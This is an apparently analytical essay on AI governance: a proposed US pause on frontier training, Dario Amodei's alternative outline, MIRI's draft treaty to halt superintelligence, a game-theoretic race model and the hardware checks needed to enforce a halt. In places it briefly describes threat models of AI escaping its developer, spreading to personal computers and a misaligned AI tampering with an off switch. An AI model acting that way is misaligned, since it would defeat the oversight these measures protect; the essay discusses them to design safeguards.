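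Prosecutors might hesitate to use the corporate death penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction for obstruction of justice in 2002, and tens of thousands of people had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Dissolving an AI company would also leave its model weights among the assets for sale, so the law would have to specify who takes custody of them. S. 2938 has a less drastic penalty, a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, or at least $365 million a year. A large company might decide to pay the fine, but a court could impose it without putting anyone out of work.

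### What ends the pause

The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Sanders's US Senate bill of March 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would ban building data centres until Congress enacted a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The September bill gives the executive branch most of the decision about when to end the pause, which the March bill leaves to Congress.

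A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary who hired quickly, issued undemanding rules and declared the job done. Weakening the pause through the yearly adjustment would be even easier. If the secretary can raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^28 operations, the pause would remain in force but affect almost no one. The bill could prevent this by capping each adjustment or, like S. 2938, by making Congress approve changes. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, since many federal departments have never strictly been "fully staffed". An expiry date would limit that risk but might end the pause before any rules existed.

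The Department of Homeland Security gives some idea of how long all this would take. President George W. Bush proposed the department in June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September, and signed the law creating it on 25 November. The department came into being on 24 January 2003, and most of its 22 component agencies joined on 1 March. It was working about three months after the signing, but it drew some 180,000 employees from existing agencies, who brought their rules with them. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the government's main body for testing advanced models is a small centre within the Commerce Department.

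Homeland Security took longer to apply new rules. In October 2006 Congress gave it six months to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, and it published an interim rule in April 2007. Companies then submitted thousands of security plans, but by late 2011 the department had not given any of them final approval. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a closer comparison in one respect, because it had to write many new rules. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its main rule on mortgage lending in January 2013.

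If the AI department opened within three months and then met a six-month deadline like the one for chemical plants, the pause could end after about nine months. If it moved at the consumer bureau's pace, the pause could last two and a half years. The longer estimate seems more realistic, because the department would have to invent methods for judging AI models, and companies would probably challenge the rules in court.

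### One company from enactment to the first rules

On the day the president signs the bill, a hypothetical company called Larkfield sells one model, which it trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. It is also training a successor that will need 4 × 10^26 operations and has used a quarter of them so far. Without the law, it would finish training in three months and release the model two months later.

On the first day, Larkfield stops the training run but keeps its released model on sale. It saves a copy of the half-trained successor, because the pause does not require it to delete anything. Larkfield has already crossed the threshold, so the law clearly applies to it. A rival that plans an equally large run but has used only 5 × 10^24 operations so far could argue that its system is not yet advanced, and keep training until just below the threshold. To prevent this, the law has to cover the compute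 a developer plans to use as well as what it has already used.

Larkfield keeps its data centre running, using the chips to serve more customers and to train small models just under the threshold, some on the released model's answers. Its engineers want to use the half-trained successor to help with programming, and its lawyers have to guess whether that counts as deployment. In the second month a researcher finds a way around the released model's safeguards. Larkfield adds an external filter and asks the government whether it may retrain the model, but the department does not yet have the staff to answer.

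Suppose the department opens in month 3 and issues its rules in month 18, between the two estimates above. Larkfield can then submit its development plan. If approval, the remaining training and the final review take three months each, the successor goes on sale in month 27 instead of month 5. A nine-month pause with the same reviews would delay it until month 18. In both cases the company waits much longer than the pause lasts.

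By then Larkfield might not want the old successor, because its researchers would have learned to train better small models. The pause would have stopped the largest training runs, as intended, but not research. Whether the delay made the public safer would depend mostly on how the department used it and on whether developers in other countries stopped too.

Sanders and Casar address foreign developers in a clause that commits the United States to seek international agreements, work with its allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The AI department and the State Department would pursue those agreements together. But the domestic pause does not depend on reaching an international agreement, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without one. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic,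 which makes the Claude models, supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions.

### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for a law on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes each of them:

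- Companies assess the risks of models that they train and use internally, as well as of those they release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed independent bodies test and audit models for national security risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
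- A new frontier model may not help to improve the capabilities of later ones for 60 to 90 days, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- The authorities can stop the training or use of extremely capable models that fail to meet safety standards.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes him as saying that a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports that he compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

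If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most six generations a year, however fast the systems worked. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. The wait would give people time to examine each model, but it would not ensure that they found its faults. Older models could also continue to do research during the wait. Ekonomist's version of the rule applies to models with significantly higher capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements.

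Amodei's outline also contains a power to halt, since its fifth principle would let the government stop a particular project. It differs from the Sanders–Casar bill mainly in its default. The bill requires developers above the threshold to stop until the government has rules and approves their plans, while Amodei's outline lets them continue until a waiting period, a failed test or an order from the authorities prevents them. If officials lack the staff or the evidence to decide, development therefore continues under Amodei's outline and stays stopped under the bill.

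Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His estimate of the American lead supports the first reason. According to Freedom Bunker, he wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up part of that lead, and a pause of two and a half years would use up all of it unless China also stopped or lacked the chips to catch up. The third reason will persuade only people who share his confidence, because someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence has little reason to want to build it first.

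Casar replied the same evening, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He repeated that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts also thought the outline would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna of California had called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal and civil liability after Amodei's first essay in September, which had no waiting period. The November outline proposes a delay instead of a ban, and none of its five principles deals with criminal penalties.

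Other critics thought it went too far. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, wrote that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control the off switch. He also argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the leading firms write the rules and shut out competitors. His objection about officials applies at least as strongly to the Sanders–Casar department, which would have wider powers.

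Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against business, and released two new frontier models the same month, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would close off the most ambitious part of its business, while a waiting period would also bind its rivals, and Anthropic already has a shorter one of its own. But Anthropic has also postponed training its next model, to its own disadvantage, so self-interest doesn't fully explain its position. Self-interest also doesn't determine whether the argument about China is correct. Anthropic's commercial interest is still a good reason for legislators to have someone other than the companies draft the definitions and exceptions.

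### Where the bill stands

Both versions were still in committee after the November midterm elections, the Senate bill in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform. They will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", and Landes (2026) notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats will control both chambers.

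Control of the chambers will not be enough, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) notes that President Trump could veto any AI law. He has spoken of superintelligence as a race that the United States must win, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out the mandatory licences for new models that are central to the bill. The sponsors also lack the support of some natural allies, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". However, several current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer whom the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*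 (2026) quotes.

British campaigners are trying a similar approach, with even less chance of immediate success. The non-profit ControlAI wrote an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Introducing a bill that is unlikely to pass still gives lawyers, officials and opponents a chance to find faults in its wording before anyone depends on it. In the Sanders–Casar bill, the first provisions to examine are the treatment of safety repairs, the meaning of "deploy" and the secretary's power to move the threshold.

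## What an international halt agreement has to contain, and how its draft ages

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American developers whether or not anyone else stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if only the United States paused. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, and in November 2025 they published a complete draft treaty.

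The four researchers work at MIRI, and two of them had already written the Off Switch proposal. Their draft has 15 articles, with notes that explain the reasoning and point to similar provisions in older treaties. They present it as an example, expect negotiators to divide its contents among several agreements, and describe its numbers as best guesses. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

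### What MIRI's draft would require

Article I obliges each member not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone in its territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector has to prove only that they broke a limit.

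Article IV sets those limits in training compute. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must report the run beforehand, show inspectors its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the upper one, so hobbyists would rarely come near either.

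The cap is deliberately below the frontier of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above the cap. Companies could keep running those models and could retrain them with up to 10^23 operations. Larkfield could therefore teach its released model to refuse a dangerous request, which would solve the problem with safety repairs that the American bill may create. However, the definition of a training run does not make clear whether successive rounds on one model add up. A company could ask for ten rounds of just under 10^23 operations, and the treaty gives inspectors no explicit ground for refusing the tenth.

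Article III would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, which can act only when both agree. A technical body under a director-general does the daily work. It maintains the list of approved techniques, proposes new limits and can authorise exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology. Either country can veto the body's decisions. The director-general can change a limit at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

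Under Article XIV the Council can also amend the treaty for every member. Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A French university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors, under rules that France could not change. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI and that a small council can decide quickly. They let negotiators decide who else might join the Council.

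Articles V to VII deal with chips, because large training runs need thousands of them. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work. Monitors would track new chips from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

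Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of training across scattered computers, and improvements in designing or making AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work members must monitor and which they must forbid, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the forbidden work. Researchers could continue with narrow applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling.

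The main American precedent for restricting the publication of research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face a similar challenge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, though some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

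### Outsiders, enforcement and withdrawal

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stay out, but would normally allow chip sales to one another. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. The limits on hardware sales give countries a practical reason to join, though a weaker one for China, which has begun to build its own supply chain.

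Taiwan needs special treatment because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and China does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

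Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It has to publish its reasons and stop once the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat the action as aggression, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

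These powers fit badly with the inspection rules. A member that suspects another of hiding a project can request a challenge inspection, which requires the suspect to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. Under the draft, the United States could claim a treaty right to bomb a secret Chinese data centre but could not inspect it without China's consent. Copying the convention's voting rule would fix this, because a council of two could then stop an inspection only if both members objected.

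The treaty has no end date, and critics object that it also has no exit plan. A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that comes from older arms treaties. Before leaving, it must surrender or disable its chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Stronger options include switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Both depend on hardware that engineers would have to develop.

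### The 2023 draft

Two years before MIRI's draft, Miotti (2023) proposed a shorter treaty with the same limit of 10^24 operations in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Unlike MIRI's draft, it would have banned possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would have become illegal to run. Developers who used between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would have had to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits.

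The treaty would leave most of its institutions to be set up later. Members would promise to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would check compliance, adjust the limits, and lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that people could build superintelligence safely. Until the agency existed, members would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, so any two countries could bring it into force, even if neither had an AI industry. A member could withdraw with six months' notice without surrendering any chips.

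MIRI's draft supplies much of what Miotti left for later, especially the governing council, the rules on chips and the enforcement powers. But it has no article on ratification, so negotiators would still have to decide whose signatures bring it into force. It also lacks one of Miotti's most useful duties, which would require each government to write an emergency plan for stopping a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model, and to test it regularly. Governments could adopt that duty without agreeing to a halt.

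### How a fixed cap ages

Miotti and MIRI both chose a limit of 10^24 operations, but that limit allowed more capable models in 2025 than in 2023 because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 3 × 10^24 operations today would need 10^24 next year, and would then be legal.

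If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a fixed cap allows what once took 9 times as much computing after two years, the interval between the two drafts, and 27 times as much after three. A developer at MIRI's cap in November 2028 could match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations from November 2025, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. To be as strict as Miotti's cap was in 2023, MIRI's would have had to be about 1.1 × 10^23.

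The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computing required halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. If it halves every five months, the yearly factor is about 5.3 and the cap ages much faster, as the table shows.

| Years since drafting | If the requirement halves every 14 months | If it falls threefold a year | If it halves every five months |
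|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 3 times | 5.3 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 9 times | 28 times |
| 3 | 5.9 times | 27 times | 147 times |
| 5 | 20 times | 243 times | 4,096 times |

Progress can also come in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could make a draft out of date within months of its completion.

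The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. At the threefold rate, keeping it equally strict would mean lowering it from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years and a fifteenth of an H100 after five. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the treaty from May 2026, gives the H100 three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after five years the rule would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

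A research ban could slow the draft's ageing only once it was in force. Researchers remain free to improve their methods while the draft is held ready for a crisis, so it becomes outdated fastest before anyone signs it.

Some of the draft's assumptions will also become outdated, and no formula can update them. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that running them could do much to bring about superintelligence. They warned that a model able to automate much of AI research would require more intrusive controls, covering its use as well as its training. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models makes sense only if models can already do a useful part of that research or soon will. MIRI's restrictions on research would apply to research done by models, but inspectors would have to distinguish that research from ordinary use.

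### Keeping the draft current

The easiest remedy is to move the numbers into an annex that officials can change without reopening the treaty. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settles the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. Scher and colleagues leave many technical details to future annexes but keep their numbers in the main text to make the agreement more concrete. A draft kept ready for a future crisis would do better with the numbers in an annex, together with a date and a rule for updating them. For example, the annex could set the cap at signature by dividing 10^24 by three for each year since November 2025.

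Members need a way to keep adjusting the agreement after they sign it. If they divided MIRI's cap by three every year, it would fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years and reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in a little over four. The treaty would then forbid training runs that had at first needed only an inspector's approval. Miotti called for a review at least once a year, by which time the drift would be threefold. If MIRI's members waited for their three-year conference, the drift would reach 27-fold, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter. The technical body can propose a lower cap at any time, but either the United States or China can veto it.

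Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But it also prevents the Council from tightening them when the two governments disagree, and a fixed cap becomes looser in practice every year that the disagreement lasts. The treaty could instead lower the cap automatically unless both governments agreed to keep it. The cap might then become too strict if the research ban worked and progress slowed, so the adjustment should depend on evidence. Article XIII already lets the technical body test models that developers train within the limits, which would show how much a given amount of computing can achieve.

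According to Chatham House, an off-the-shelf agreement needs a settled core, including the wording and the general approach to compliance, as well as modular parts. The states that carry it out also have to be ready to use existing enforcement bodies, alone or alongside new ones.

MIRI's draft meets these requirements only in part. Its core is clear, but MIRI's researchers settled it among themselves, whereas the US government supported the draft behind the Kigali Amendment. Some parts, such as the chip inventory, would work on their own. The compute cap and the research restrictions would not, because the cap weakens quickly without the restrictions, and nobody can check either one without knowing where the chips are. The third requirement is the hardest to meet, because governments could use their export controls and intelligence agencies but would have to create the technical body from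 scratch.

### When a halt would serve a state's interest

Even a current, well-written draft would be useless if every government expected to gain more by racing, as critics of a moratorium often argue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines this argument with game theory, the study of how people or states choose when the result also depends on what others choose. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

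In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses develops more slowly but takes no risk of losing control. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both. Winning safely is worth 1, and four other quantities determine the outcome:

- C is the cost of losing control. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
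- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race without a catastrophe receives 1 − W, so it receives nothing if W is 1.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the laggard.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, a small lead says little about who will win.

Δ and σ together give p, the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It is one half if they are level. A mutual pause lasts if neither state would gain by breaking it. The laggard has more reason to break it, because racing gives it a chance to overtake, so the pause is stable when the laggard's condition holds:

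C ≥ (W ÷ r) × (1 − e^(−r ÷ σ)) × p − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, 0.15, and e is about 2.718. For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the right-hand side is about 1.6. Both would therefore keep to the pause if they thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win was good. This threshold rises to 3.6 if the leader's chance of winning rises to 88 per cent. It falls to 0.8 if the states are evenly matched and the winner's advantage is only 0.7.

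A state that expects its rival to race needs a much stronger reason to pause. With evenly matched states and the same settings, C has to be at least 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. A prepared treaty is most useful in this middle range, because it lets each side commit and check on the other. No wording would help below 1.6, and the states would hardly need a treaty above 8.9. When one state is ahead, another outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

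When both states pause in the model, they continue with greater care and one of them still wins the race safely, whereas under MIRI's halt nobody gets the prize. A rough correction is to let V be the value each state places on the present balance, on the same scale, and to assume that a state that broke the halt would certainly win. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, and the halt is stable if C is at least (0.85 − V) ÷ 0.15. If V is 0.5, C has to be at least 2.3, and if V is 0.2, at least 4.3. To accept a real halt, governments would have to fear superintelligence more than the model's 1.6 suggests. A state that is happy with its present position would also accept a halt more readily than one that expects to decline.

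The 15 per cent risk is also open to dispute. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, which they note are highly uncertain. If leaders believed that the risk was 5 per cent, the figure for level states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Leaders act on their own beliefs about the danger, and these may differ widely between two governments, but the model gives both the same value of C. It also has only two players, who choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect additional countries to make a stable moratorium less likely, and they note that elected governments may put the next election ahead of a long-term national interest. They add that self-interest may not be enough without a means of checking compliance.

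To show that governments are moving towards a pause, they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity. Their most recent example of government action is the Seoul summit of May 2024. President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Public concern has evidently risen, but it is much less clear that governments' estimate of C has.

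A warning shot could change that estimate quickly. If the incident showed how much damage an advanced system could do to a rival, it could also make governments think W is larger, which would make racing more attractive. The model does not predict which effect would be stronger.

### Leicht's objection

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the main obstacle to an AI treaty is that the governments that matter do not want one, for much the same reasons that Wilkinson and colleagues give. He thinks researchers are wrong to expect a good enough design to overcome this. He therefore considers it almost impossible to write international rules before advanced AI arrives. His example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the main naval powers. An expensive naval arms race had continued for more than three years after the First World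 War, despite every reasonable argument against it. The powers agreed to stop only once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

He also thinks AI changes too fast for diplomacy. Governments will revise their opinion of AI several times during a long negotiation, and each time they may reopen settled points. The EU AI Act began as a technical product law. It almost failed when AI became politically important and ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had negotiated its compromises.

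The usual reply, from Chatham House, is that governments can draft a text in calm times and leave formal agreement and entry into force until later. This answers part of the objection, because a draft does not need favourable incentives until governments try to adopt it. It does not answer the argument about changing priorities, since a treaty against superintelligence may be of little use to leaders who are meeting because AI has caused mass unemployment.

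The Washington treaty supports both sides. Leicht is right that the change in incentives came first. But when the conference opened on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, presented a detailed plan that his officials had prepared in secret, naming ships for each navy to scrap. The powers signed the treaty less than three months later. The plan could not have created the willingness to disarm, but it let the delegates start with specific ships. Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a precedent for setting a cap below what countries already have. The treaty also shows the risk of an incomplete cap, because it limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, and the navies then competed to build cruisers.

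Leicht wants proposals "in the drawer" that leaders could use at a 2 a.m. crisis meeting. He expects agreements to follow particular shocks and to be narrow, like the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He thinks the proposals should consist of parts that work separately and should use the language of the relevant policy area. He mainly objects to large treaties that create new institutions, and MIRI's draft as a whole is such a treaty. He also warns that hurried agreements can be disastrous, citing the Treaty of Versailles as a case where leaders ignored their experts.

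MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole text at once either. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each starts to track its own chips and AI research. They would then notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits and jointly test ways to check compliance. The early steps are close to the narrow proposals that Leicht wants, and most would be worth having even if a halt never followed. For an AI treaty, the nearest equivalent of Hughes's list of ships would be an inventory of chip clusters, which governments could begin to compile now.

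## Verification that must be built before a halt can be enforced

Compiling an inventory of the world's chip clusters would take much longer than writing the treaty that requires one. After Chernobyl, experts agreed on two conventions in under four weeks, but these committed governments only to warn and help each other. A halt would require governments to stop something they could continue in secret. Checking that they had stopped would require equipment lists, trained inspectors, rights of entry and, for some purposes, chips that nobody makes yet.

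*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that checks built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Hiring more engineers might speed up development, but the later four years depend mostly on how fast data centres replace their chips.

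### What the Off Switch consists of

No button exists that can halt AI, despite the name "Off Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many of them. In testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian members of parliament "We're not there yet" about the ability to agree on limits and enforce them.

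Barnett and Scher expect an Off Switch to have several levels, which would differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it stops. They divide a halt into three stages. Governments first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. They then pause frontier development for months or years, which the United States might do alone if its lead were large enough. The last stage, a worldwide moratorium of years or decades, needs the most verification because every country would want proof that the others had stopped. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher acknowledged that plans for an Off Switch still had no concrete goal. They also left open who should control it, how to weigh false alarms against acting too late, and how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from using it.

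*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that could support a halt. It rates a measure's readiness as high if no technological hurdle remains, medium if using it in practice would take significant effort, and low if nobody has a working prototype. A high rating does not mean that a measure is in use. Data centre inspections rate high, for example, but no international body carries them out.

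Barnett and colleagues think shutting down a rogue AI in the emergency stage would be fairly simple if it were running only in data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could stop it, and the last resorts they suggest studying include cutting off parts of the electrical grid.

A halt on development depends on five kinds of check, listed below roughly in order of lead time. Barnett and colleagues rate readiness but do not estimate lead times, so the positions of chip production and research are inferred from those ratings.

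### Finding and counting chips

To find existing chips and identify their owners, governments would combine manufacturers' sales records, compulsory reports from owners, satellite images, electricity data and tips from informants. Scher and colleagues propose registering clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day of a treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years.

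These deadlines closely match the time needed to exceed the treaty's training cap of 10^24 operations. By their calculations, 10,000 H100s could do that in 1.2 days, 1,000 in about 12 days, 100 in about 117 days and 16 in two years. If inspectors found a 1,000-chip cluster a month late, it could already have finished a forbidden run and started another.

Satellites can find only the larger sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit at about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A building with that many chips needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a site of its size. A building with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One researcher's program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10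 megawatts in its sample and none of the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

How useful satellites are therefore depends on the cap. An undetected cluster of just under 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap in little more than a day and reach the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill in about 12 days. It would need more than three years to reach 10^27, the cap in two other proposals. Satellites could help to enforce a cap that high, but enforcing a low one would depend almost entirely on records, inspections and informants.

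Records of who owns AI chips are incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Someone evading the halt could buy chips through intermediaries or claim that working chips had broken. Because of the second risk, the draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

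In 2026 the companies hold most of the sales records, and there is no international register. The longer it takes to create one, the more computing power it will have to cover. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years.

### Controlling chip production

A register soon goes out of date if new chips can bypass it. Monitors would therefore work in the plants that make and assemble processors and memory, counting the chips produced, recording each one's identity and following it to a declared data centre.

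Production of advanced AI chips is unusually easy to monitor because few companies can do it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The draft treaty would stop production at any plant whose output monitors could not track. Other governments could verify a shutdown using satellite images and electricity use, so Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of verified shutdowns as high and that of inspections at working plants as medium.

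A simpler proposal is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could verify it without examining anyone's software, and one state might impose it on the others as a last resort. But existing chips would keep running, so the moratorium would achieve less with each year it was delayed.

A party evading the halt would have more success stealing chips in transit than building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret production of frontier chips infeasible at present, though it would become easier if dangerous AI needed fewer or simpler chips. China's growing domestic chip industry is another difficulty, because foreign monitors would need China's consent to enter the plants. Export controls in 2026 restrict who may buy advanced chips and the machines for making them, but according to Ansari they do not by themselves provide a way to check where a chip goes or how its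 owner uses it after the sale.

### Bringing chips into monitored data centres

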